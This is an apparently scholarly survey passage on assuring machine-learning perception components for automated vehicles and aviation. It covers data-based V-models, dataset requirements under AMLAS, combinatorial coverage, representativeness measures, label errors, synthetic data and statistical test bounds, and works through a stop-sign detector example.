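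### A V-model built around data

The same four authors had published a more detailed proposal in July 2024, *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024). It begins by comparing three newer development processes. VVM, a German research project, extended the V-model by dividing the open world into a manageable set of driving scenarios. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, predicts before deployment how safe its cars will be, then checks the predictions against the cars' record on the road. Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars, where more than 200 triggers pick out situations in which the network has probably made a mistake. Tesla labels these cases automatically, adds them to the training data and retrains the network. Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla has not explained the safety argument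 for moving a network from silent testing to real driving.

They combined ideas from all three in what they call the iterative data-based V-model. A team building a pedestrian detector for city streets would work down the left side of the V like this:

1. It defines the operational design domain of the whole car, such as city streets by day and at dusk.
2. It derives the conditions and requirements for the detector alone.
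3. It translates these into a description of data, called the data-specific ODD. This might require images of wheelchair users, low light and people partly hidden by cars.
4. It sets requirements for generating the data, called the data design domain, and separately decides which kinds of network are permissible.
5. It generates a simulated dataset, chooses a network and trains it.

The third step has no counterpart in the conventional V-model. Ullrich and colleagues added it because automotive and AI experts use different terms and know different things, so requirements can lose some of their meaning when passed from one group to the other.

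On the right side of the V, the team first tests the detector on simulated images held back from training. It then collects real images, adapts the detector to some of them and tests it on the rest. Next, the detector runs in real traffic without influencing the car. It then helps control a car, first on a proving ground and finally in road tests. The team monitors the detector after release and starts a new round at the top of the V if it finds a serious deficiency.

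The model includes a procedure for tracing failures. Suppose the detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk, and the team has concluded that the data were at fault. It then checks where the missed case lies:

| Where the missed case lies | What went wrong | What the team revises |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the data design domain | The dataset lacks examples that the requirements called for | The dataset |
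| Outside the data design domain but inside the data-specific ODD | The requirements for generating data left out a case | The data design domain and everything after it |
| Outside the data-specific ODD | The description of the data left out a case | The data-specific ODD and everything after it |

This restores some of the traceability that learned components lose, because a team can trace the failure to a document and correct it. The procedure works only if the team already knows the data were at fault, and Ullrich and colleagues give no test for that. If the dataset contains a thousand wheelchair users at dusk and the detector still misses one, the cause might be the choice of network, the training or the mix of examples.

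They also don't say how large the real dataset should be, because that depends on the function and its safety argument. They illustrate the model with an academic sketch of motorway driving and did not use the model to build anything. They deliberately left the safety argument out of the model so that it would suit any system, and they acknowledge that the model therefore "does not inherently ensure the development of safe systems".

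The extended V-model is largely a process. The team writes documents in a fixed order, derives each from the one before, matches them with tests and traces failures back to them. In doing so, it writes down many of the assumptions that the survey describes as implicit in data. The most detailed data-driven proposal therefore brings back specification in a new form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly says that the safety argument for a trained model relies heavily on the team's testing procedures and on a well-documented development process with justified decisions.

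### The authors' view in 2026

In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) maintain that assurance must shift towards data. They group ISO/PAS 8800, which had appeared by then, with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as useful guidance that engineers still find hard to apply consistently to complex systems built from data. They again mention integrity levels designed for AI as a sign of the shift and list many open questions, as they did before.

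Ullrich and colleagues also expect modular assurance, in which engineers approve each module separately and rely on fixed interfaces between them, to reach its limits in newer designs. It works as long as information flows only from perception to prediction to planning, but in the newer designs information also flows back. A car might predict that another driver will give way because it plans to go first, and plan to go first because of that prediction. Each module can meet its specification and pass permissible values to the next while the car as a whole drives too aggressively. They think, however, that engineers could extend versions of modular assurance that define the interfaces through data.

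This strengthens the case for testing the whole system, but the problem isn't specific to machine learning, since two hand-written modules could fall into the same circular reasoning. The 2026 paper also supports conventional engineering more than its title might suggest. It argues for keeping engineered subsystems and narrow, task-specific networks that already work well, partly because people can explain and debug them more easily.

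They also describe control theory, the mathematics of steering dynamic systems, as a complementary source of methods. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues had proposed using system analysis to study the process that generates the data, and the way an AI system abstracts from it, in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025). They call this "data control" and present it as a new perspective for others to develop, so it does not yet supply the general method that the survey found missing.

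### Difficulties that come from the open world

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, object that researchers, standards and regulators separate AI problems from other safety problems too sharply. The group includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN, the chip maker Infineon and the German railways, as well as the Technical University of Braunschweig. They argue that some risks affect any automated car, whatever software it runs, because developers can't foresee every situation it will meet or predict how people will behave, and because sensors have noise and a limited view. Other risks come from learned components. Engineers can't follow the inner workings of a large network, a small change in its input can alter its output sharply, and its quality depends on the labels and balance of its dataset.

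They illustrate this with a hypothetical car that drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The engineers start with the car's behaviour, before deciding how to implement it. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed too high to stop in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The engineers then find that their specification omits hidden areas where a person might be standing. This omission would endanger the pedestrian just as much if all the software were written by hand. They correct it by adding hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and requiring the car to respond to people who might be in them. The learned component's training set must therefore include labelled hidden areas.

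The example supports their case well, because the analysis reveals the gap before anyone has collected data. A team that started from a dataset would count how many of the pedestrians visible in the images its detector missed, and could reach a very low error rate without considering the space behind a parked van.

But the example is favourable. Suppose the pedestrian is standing unobstructed in fog, and the detector misses them even though the specification covers fog and the dataset contains plenty of it. A better analysis of the car's behaviour would not have prevented this. Nolte and colleagues accept that such risks are specific to AI. The two sources of risk are also hard to separate completely, since developers use learning for perception largely because the world is too open for hand-written rules. Pedestrian detection in city traffic has no conventional alternative of similar quality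 that would face the same difficulties.

Nolte and colleagues make a good case that rigorous analysis finds some hazards that a dataset would not reveal. They also conclude that engineering rigour is "a necessary condition for building safe AI-based systems", but they have not shown this, because their case study is invented and they do not compare systems built with and without such rigour. They describe their approach as a starting point, because engineers still lack an established way to derive performance criteria for a learned component from the safety goals of the whole car.

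Nolte and colleagues differ from Ullrich and colleagues less than their positions suggest. Both groups want developers to define the operational design domain carefully, monitor cars in the field and update them when an assumption turns out to be wrong. They disagree mainly about where to focus effort. Ullrich and colleagues put their hopes in better ways to analyse data, while Nolte and colleagues think developers should do more before they collect any.

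### Process as a source of prior belief

Nolte and colleagues draw on the account of engineering rigour given by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. He says a careful process gives engineers a strong prior belief, in the Bayesian sense, that a system is safe, which they then confirm or refute through verification and validation. Koopman argues that machine learning "breaks the Vee" because it removes the rigour that justified the strong prior. Shaw cites the same argument and gives the reason that machine learning is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

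A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a prior can contribute. Suppose a program is either sound, in which case it never fails, or flawed, in which case each use has a probability *q* of failing. Let *p* be the prior probability that it is sound. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that it is flawed is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

Suppose *q* is one in a thousand. After 1,000 successful tests, an observer who knows nothing about the process and starts at *p* = 50% still puts the chance of a flaw at 27%, while one who trusts the process and starts at 99% puts it at 0.37%. The first observer would need about 5,600 successful tests to become that confident, so trust in the process is worth about 4,600 tests. If a flawed program fails only once in a billion uses, the same trust is worth about 4.6 billion tests. This is why the safety argument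 for flight control software relies so heavily on process.

A single failure refutes the belief that the program is sound. Learned components usually fail some of their tests, so no process can justify the belief that such a component never fails. The prior has to be a belief about how often it fails, and that kind of prior contributes less. Suppose trust in the process is equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 earlier tests, and the team now observes 20 failures in 10,000 new ones. Pooling the two gives 21 failures in 11,000 tests, or 0.19%, compared with 0.20% from the new tests alone. The prior barely changes the estimate because failures are frequent enough to count. It would matter a great deal if the claimed failure rate were one in ten million, since 10,000 tests would then probably show no failures.

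This favours the data-driven side where error rates are high enough to measure, as they often are for a single detector. But the 0.20% figure is reliable only if the test images resemble those the car will meet, the labels are correct and nobody used the test images in training. The test result can't confirm these conditions, so an assessor has to check them against records of how the team chose, labelled and stored its data, which are records of a process. Nolte and colleagues extend Koopman's account in a similar direction. They argue that the challenge in an open world is to form well-informed priors about the car's surroundings, document the assumptions behind them and revise them throughout the life of the system.

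### Evidence that process reduces failures

A strong prior needs its own justification, and the most direct would be a record showing that software developed under a demanding standard fails less often. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method's past successes, a 99% belief that the next product will succeed requires 98 comparable projects, all known to have succeeded. Operating experience could hardly ever show this if success means less than one failure per billion hours.

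Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 about the lack of evidence for the recommended practices, and Shaw's keynote of July 2026 suggests that little has changed. In her view, software engineers have failed to develop a systematic understanding of the relative merits of their assurance techniques. They lack even the consistent descriptions needed to compare them, apart from small tables that practitioners have made for one another. She proposes a "field guide" listing each technique's cost, the properties it examines and how much confidence it gives. These are the judgements of experienced researchers, and neither publication reports a systematic search for studies that relate compliance to failure rates, so there may be individual studies that support the standards or count against them.

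Such studies would be hard to interpret because companies do not assign integrity levels at random. The most critical software tends to get more experienced engineers, simpler designs and more money, any of which could reduce failures without the prescribed methods. Civil aviation's good safety record is hard to attribute to those methods for the same reason, since aircraft also have redundant systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations. The evidence for individual activities is firmer. When a code review finds a fault and the team removes it, the program improves. But this does not show how many faults remain, or whether the whole set of activities for ASIL D makes software ten times more reliable than the set for ASIL B or barely more reliable.

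The evidence that data-driven assurance produces safer systems is no better. In their paper on the V-model, Ullrich and colleagues chose to study Waymo's method partly because its cars had performed comparatively well. But Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps, and it assesses the management of its process as well as its technical evidence, so we can't tell from its record which of these made the difference. In the survey, Ullrich and colleagues name Cruise alongside Waymo as a company that gradually hands over responsibility to its cars under the supervision of trained staff. They also say that when a catastrophic deficiency comes to light, the cars should lose their approval and development should start again, and their example is Cruise, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian.

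## Using datasets as the specification

Ullrich and colleagues and Nolte and colleagues both want developers to think carefully about what a dataset should contain. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, treats this as a matter of writing requirements for data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the building of a safety case for a learned component into six stages, one of which covers data. For a pedestrian detector, that stage goes roughly like this:

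1. The team starts from the operational design domain (ODD) and lists the attributes that could affect detection, with the values each can take. Lighting might be sunlight, cloud, street lighting or headlights only.
2. It writes data requirements, which state what the images and labels must be like if a detector trained on them is to meet its safety requirements.
3. It collects and labels images, adds artificial ones where it can't get real ones, and logs its decisions.
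4. It checks the finished datasets against the data requirements.
5. It fills each gap it finds or writes down why the gap is acceptable.

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes a similar document, a "data set specification" that turns the ODD into a list of attributes and sets rules for verifying the collection. ISO/PAS 8800 has comparable requirements for cars. Hawkins (2025) writes in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that teams must trace dataset requirements to safety requirements and analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate them. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the terminology, measurement and management of data quality for machine learning in general, so a safety team using it still has to work out which shortcomings could harm people.

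### Four properties of data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties. Relevance is the extent to which the data match the system and surroundings in which the component will work. Completeness is the extent to which they cover the listed conditions. Accuracy is the extent to which samples and labels match the truth, and balance concerns how many samples each class or condition has. AMLAS leaves the thresholds to the team, so the numbers in these examples are invented:

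| Property | Requirement for a pedestrian detector | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from a camera 1.2 to 1.5 m above the road, with the production camera's resolution | Read the recording details stored with each image |
| Completeness | At least 500 images show pedestrians in each of the four lighting conditions | Count images by lighting tag |
| Accuracy | Each label gives the position of the part of the pedestrian nearest the roadway, to within 10 cm | Have a second team measure a random sample |
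| Balance | Wheelchair users make up at least 5% of the pedestrians in each lighting condition | Count labels |

Each requirement rules out a particular mistake. The relevance requirement excludes aerial photographs, and the accuracy requirement prevents one labeller from marking a pedestrian's feet while another marks the middle of the body. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the balance requirement with a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure. Men provided 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. The requirements also need updating because, as Saeeda and Abraham note, a sensor upgrade can change the resolution, range or field of view, and older images may then no longer be relevant.

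A dataset can meet such requirements and still be poorly suited to its task. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to a detector of British traffic signs, using images from German roads. One requirement allows only signs found on UK roads, so the team removes the others, but the dataset still lacks British signs that Germany doesn't have. Another requires equal numbers of every sign. The team has too few examples of certain wildlife warnings, so it merges them into one class, which balances the counts but leaves the detector unable to tell those signs apart. That is probably harmless for wildlife warnings but would be dangerous for speed limits, so an assessor has to check the reasons for such changes as well as the counts.

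### Counting combinations

Pedestrians differ in size and clothing, and the time of day, type of junction, background and weather also vary. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues conclude that no team can build a test set with every combination of these attributes. Ten attributes with four values each would give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

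Engineers who test conventional software have the same problem and often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720. A single image covers 45 of these at once, so a well-designed set of about 30 images can cover them all. The numbers grow quickly when the team considers more attributes together:

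| Attributes taken together | Combinations of values to cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 720 |
| 3 | 7,680 |
| 4 | 53,760 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the number of different *t*-way combinations in the dataset divided by the number of valid combinations. It also compares two datasets by the share of combinations in one that the other lacks. If images from the road contain 700 different pairs of values and the training set lacks 35 of them, that share is 5%.

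The word "valid" excludes combinations that can't occur. A component used only during take-off will never encounter a stationary aircraft at 15,000 ft, since no runway is that high. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes grouping related parameters and removing impossible combinations before measuring coverage. Unlikely combinations have to stay if the requirement is to cover everything.

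Even a short list of attributes can produce a requirement that no available dataset meets. In the traffic sign example, the team lists six attributes: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage and how much of the sign is hidden. These have 1,728 possible combinations, and the dataset is required to include samples of every viable one. With 43 types of sign, the total is 74,304 combinations. Hawkins gives the dataset's size as about 52,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, the dataset could meet the requirement only if at least 30% or so of the combinations were impossible. The reported check found too few images with heavy rain, but a count for one attribute doesn't show which combinations are missing.

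Pairwise coverage is achievable, but it misses failures that depend on three or more attributes. A dataset might include a wheelchair user at dusk, a wheelchair user partly hidden by a car at noon, and a partly hidden pedestrian on foot at dusk. These images cover every pairing of wheelchair user, partly hidden and dusk, but none shows all three together.

The usual defence is that few failures require so many conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. It recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites similar evidence that testing two-way to four-way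 combinations can find over 90% of software failures, and describes the approach as a good fit for object-detection networks.

That evidence comes from conventional software, where one test per combination often suffices. NIST gives the example of a fault triggered by "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", and a program with this fault fails whenever both conditions hold. But two photographs of a wheelchair user at dusk can differ in millions of pixels, and a detector may find the person in one and miss them in the other. If it misses 10% of the people in some combination, there is a 90% chance that a single test image won't reveal the problem. The team needs 29 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

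What a coverage figure guarantees also depends on how the team divides conditions into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. For example, pairwise coverage requires an image with both rain and fog if they are separate attributes, but not if "weather" is one attribute with the values clear, rain, fog and snow.

### How often each condition occurs

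Coverage records whether a condition occurs in the data, but not how often. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects both completeness and representativeness, which means that the data follow the distribution set out for the ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the target share *P* of each condition with its share *Q* in the data:

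*D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

*D* is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose a car meets 50% of its pedestrians by day, 30% at dusk and 20% at night, while the pedestrians in the dataset are split 90%, 8% and 2%. Then *D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) ≈ 0.56. The dataset includes all three conditions, so its coverage is 100%, but Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a *D* of 0.5 or more as a fail.

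They tried the measure on 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft, recorded for an experimental system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. They divided the height difference between the two aircraft into 100 bands. About 90% of the bands contained data, but most of the data lay within 500 ft of zero, and *D* was 1.04. The same data rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option, was not useful because with so many rows even negligible deviations are statistically significant.

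EASA sets no thresholds for these measures, so whether a dataset passes can depend on which one the team chooses. It also depends on the target distribution. Stefani and colleagues based theirs on expert judgement instead of operational records and assumed that height differences follow a normal distribution across the whole range. They simulated near-collisions, where small height differences would be expected, so the target may be wrong rather than the data.

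Completeness and representativeness also conflict. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports that choosing test images for two-way, three-way and then four-way coverage made the selection less and less like the training data. A test set full of rare conditions reveals more weaknesses but gives a misleading overall error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and 2% of the pedestrians it meets in traffic are in fog. It misses 1.38% of pedestrians in traffic, but 10.5% in a test set where half of them are in fog. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs in real use and weight the results accordingly.

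### Errors in the labels

A detector learns from labels, and testers use labels to judge its output. Checking a sample of labels makes it fairly easy to find occasional slips, such as a box around the wrong object. But if a team checks 300 random labels and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% are wrong, which is a weak basis for claiming that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand.

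Consistent labelling mistakes are worse, because if every labeller skips people sitting on the kerb, the detector learns to skip them too, and the test counts those misses as correct. Agreement between labellers doesn't expose this. AMLAS lists agreement by at least three people as one form of evidence for accuracy, but it also cites a study of eye scans by Krause and colleagues in which the same model had 30% fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore probably errors in the majority-vote labels. The figure comes from medical diagnosis, and pedestrians are usually easier to recognise, so it doesn't show how many label errors a road dataset contains.

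Errors can also enter the data between recording and training. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft. The wrong value is well inside the permitted range, so a range check accepts it.

### Test data and rare cases

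Besides the usual training, validation and test sets, AMLAS requires verification data, which people outside the development team collect and keep hidden from the developers. Once the developers consider a model ready for release, it has to pass a test on these data. The data are kept hidden because developers who know about a failing image can usually find a model that handles it without fixing the wider class of failures it belongs to.

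Storing training and test images in separate folders does not make them independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 150 nearly identical pictures of someone who waits at a crossing for five seconds. If the team sets aside a random 20% of the images for testing, about 30 of those pictures go into the test set, and the detector has already been trained on nearly identical ones. Dividing the data by journey or location avoids this. EASA's guidance also covers the independence of datasets, but Stefani and colleagues assumed independence in their study and did not assess it.

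Paterson and colleagues do not require verification data to be balanced or complete, because the data is meant to reveal realistic ways the component can fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car using its main beam in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. This situation lies within the operational design domain (ODD), but recordings of ordinary driving are unlikely to include it.

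Some cases are too dangerous to record, such as a young child crossing in front of a fast car. AMLAS allows the team to explain such a gap in writing. The explanation may justify the missing images, but it is not evidence that the detector would see the child.

### Simulated and synthetic data

Synthetic images, either rendered in a simulator or made by altering real photographs, can fill some of these gaps. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose using the requirements to find gaps in a dataset, then filling them with synthetic images. In Hawkins's example, the team added fog with simple mathematical models and rain and glare with generative AI, and checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

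An altered image can look real to a person and still differ from a real one in ways that affect a detector. Hawkins reports that the chosen model met the required mean average precision of 0.9 at haze levels up to 0.5. This score combines how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places them. The haze level is a setting in the software that alters the images. The team still has to show what visibility in metres it corresponds to, and that real fog of that density is no harder for the detector. If the same software also made the fog in the training images, a good score may only show that the detector has learned that software's version of fog.

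The direct test is to compare error rates on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. Hawkins reports no such comparison. Neither does *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), which leaves to further research whether synthetic test data can replace collected data. Under AMLAS, the team should identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they are immaterial to safety, but AMLAS doesn't include a way to measure them. For now, synthetic data are better at revealing possible weaknesses than at ruling them out. The team can use artificial fog to find failures to look for on the road, but a detector that passes still needs to be tested on images of real fog.

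### Choosing data that expose failures

Sahu and Carlan's method uses synthetic data this way. It borrows from defect-based testing of conventional software, in which a good test case is one likely to reveal a defect at reasonable cost. The team measures its test set with a metric, such as pairwise coverage, and adds data where the set falls short. It then runs the component on the new data. A drop in performance means the new data have exposed a weakness, so the team keeps them and repeats the process with another metric.

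They tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and another that marks the pixels of a railway track. The track score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

| Component and measure | What Sahu and Carlan added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | Snow | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs, share missed | Images built to fill gaps in neuron coverage | 3.33% | 98.33% |
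| Railway track, overlap score | Fog | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway track, overlap score | Sensor noise | 57.89% | Under 5% |

The snow result gives a manufacturer good reason to collect real images of stop signs in snow. The figure of 98.33% is harder to interpret, because Sahu and Carlan generated those images to produce missing patterns of neuron activity, and some may no longer look much like stop signs. A rule that favours whatever lowers performance would select meaningless images most of all. They do say that a team must filter suggestions by how likely they are in real life, since a coverage tool may propose a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. That filtering takes human judgement. Sahu and Carlan also made the test sets difficult on purpose, so the failure rates in the table don't show how often a system would fail in use.

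### The attribute that nobody listed

Before Sahu and Carlan added fog, the railway test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. Its only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence of fog did not lower the coverage figure.

Every coverage figure depends on a list of attributes that people wrote. A dataset can replace a definition of "pedestrian", but people still have to describe the world in which pedestrians appear. That description is a specification and, like any other, can be incomplete.

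Kaakai and colleagues, whose work feeds into the aviation standard for learned components, account for this problem in how they describe an ODD. They define it by parameters and their permitted ranges, and classify the data a component may encounter as nominal if they lie inside the ODD and as outliers if they lie outside it. "Novelty" data lie inside it only because the description lacks a parameter. In their example, engineers describe take-off by altitude and Mach number, which is airspeed relative to the speed of sound, but leave out air temperature. On a warm day the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The component then treats an aircraft that belongs at Mach 0.3 as if it were at Mach 0.225, even though every input looks normal.

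A monitor generally can't detect novelty data in operation, because if engineers had known what to look for, they would have made it a parameter. A monitor may still detect the effect if the component's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on careful work on the parameter list during development.

Checklists can help with that work. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes CV-HAZOP, a list of more than 1,000 visual hazards from a systematic risk analysis. Sahu and Carlan explain that it combines parameters with guide words. For example, combining the parameter "light source intensity" with the guide word "more" leads to overexposed objects. Recordings can also reveal omissions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes de Gelder and colleagues' measure of how much recorded driving fits a catalogue of scenario types. A low value means cars have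 met situations missing from the catalogue.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives the ODD itself from recorded data. The method places a small region around each recorded point and joins the regions into one domain. It was tested on two collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs were already known. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the points in one ODD and 46% in the other, because the recordings did not cover large parts of them. The derived domain includes any unsafe conditions that were recorded and omits safe ones that were not. The method also works only with parameters that someone chose to record, so it could not have discovered the effect of air temperature from a log of altitude and Mach number.

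## Statistical testing of a learned component

A team can run its detector on a set of test images and count the misses. Statistical testing turns that count into a claim, with a stated level of confidence, about how often the detector will fail in use. The calculation needs only inputs and outcomes, so it works for a neural network as well as for conventional software. But it depends on several assumptions about how the team obtained and used its images, and the team can't confirm these from the count.

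### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that the component fails on a demand, meaning one occasion on which it has to act, such as one encounter with a stop sign. It passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a failure probability below *p* with confidence *C*, the team needs so many tests that a component at or above *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

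(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.000100005, or about 30,000 tests. At 95% confidence, the result is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small, so a claim ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests. If we count hours instead of demands, a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours needs the three billion hours of testing that made testing infeasible for flight control software. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer tests than making the claim stricter. In the first example, going from 95% to 99.99% confidence raises the total to about 92,000 tests, roughly three times as many.

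Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" here means a run without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true failure rate were worse than the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the component meets the bound. If every detector a supplier submits is worse than the bound, up to 5% of them will pass even though none meets it.

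A test that allows no failures can also reject good detectors. A detector that fails half as often as the claim permits has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. To have a 90% chance, a detector must fail less than once in about 284,000 demands, a rate 28 times lower than the claim requires.

### Allowing some failures

Most learned components fail some tests, so teams usually need a version of the bound that allows for failures. If a component fails *k* of *n* tests, the upper bound on its failure probability is the value of *p* that solves

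Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − *C*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tests fail. The left side is the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer. Any *p* above the solution would make so good a result less likely than 1 − *C*. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier formula. For a claim of less than 0.0001 at 95% confidence, it gives these test plans:

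| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a detector with half the claimed failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |
| 50 | 633,000 | Over 99% |

All five plans give a detector that fails once in 10,000 demands the same 5% chance of passing, but the longer plans are less likely to reject a good detector. The team has to choose its plan in advance. If it starts with the first plan and moves to the next whenever it sees one failure too many, a bad detector gets several attempts, and its total chance of passing rises above 5%.

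### The stop-sign example

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this bound to a component that tells a car whether an image contains a stop sign. The dangerous failure is a missed sign that the component does not flag as doubtful, because the car may then cross the junction without stopping. The paper sets a target of 0.002 for the probability of this failure and requires 99.99% confidence. Its safety case includes both this calculation and a separate argument that the team has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

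The test set has 100,000 images, all of which show a stop sign, since an image without one can't produce a miss. A detector exactly at the target would miss around 200 of them, give or take about 14 by chance. To show at the required confidence that a detector meets the target, the team has to see fewer than 149 misses. A detector therefore has to be clearly better than the target to pass. One with a true miss rate of 0.0015 would miss 150 images on average and fail about half the time.

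This test covers only the conditions in which the component is meant to work, which are public roads in Germany. But a driver may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. Let *t* be the upper bound from testing and *s* the probability that the car uses the component outside its intended conditions. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside them, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

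probability of a dangerous failure ≤ *t*(1 − *s*) + *s*

With *s* = 0.0005, *t* can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The team can now allow only about 106 misses instead of 149, because a quarter of the target is reserved for untested situations.

A monitor that flags doubtful outputs while the car is driving has the opposite effect. Suppose the detector misses 200 test images and the monitor flags 85 of those misses. That is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the team can claim only about 30%. Kläs and colleagues call this lower bound the detection probability, here *d*, and subtract it:

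probability of a dangerous failure ≤ *t*(1 − *s* − *d*) + *s*

The permitted *t* rises to about 0.0021. But the team can measure the monitor only on images that the detector misses, so a better detector leaves less data for testing the monitor. If the monitor flagged the same share of 100 misses, the team could claim a detection probability of only about 25%.

The car can also use its GPS position to detect that it has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all use outside the intended conditions happens abroad and that the car detects 99% of it. This removes 49.5% of the *s* at the end of the formula and raises the permitted *t* to about 0.0025. They also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs but would not give them similar credit, because measuring how many out-of-scope inputs such a detector catches would again require a representative sample of everything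 outside the intended conditions.

Label errors can hide misses, so they reduce the permitted rate. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every label error hides a dangerous failure, and add the label error rate to the measured failure rate. An error rate of 0.001 lowers the number of misses allowed in the basic test from 149 to 64. It affects the other versions in the same way:

| Terms in the calculation | Permitted rate with perfect labels | Permitted rate with 0.1% wrong labels |
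|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with a monitor for doubtful outputs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with the monitor and a GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, no result in the basic test could meet the target, even one with no misses. Showing with 99.99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong would require rechecking about 9,200 labels and finding no errors.

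### Measurements and expert estimates

The inputs to this calculation come from different kinds of evidence:

| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the test set | Fewer than 149 allowed | Measurement |
| Share of misses the monitor flags | 85 of 200, so at least 30% | Measurement |
| Label error rate | 0.1% | Measurement, by having several people label the same images |
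| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.05% | Expert estimate, supported by data on where cars have driven and how often signs change |
| Share of that use that happens abroad | 50% | Analysis of the intended conditions |
| Share of use abroad that GPS reveals | 99% | Existing data and expert opinion |

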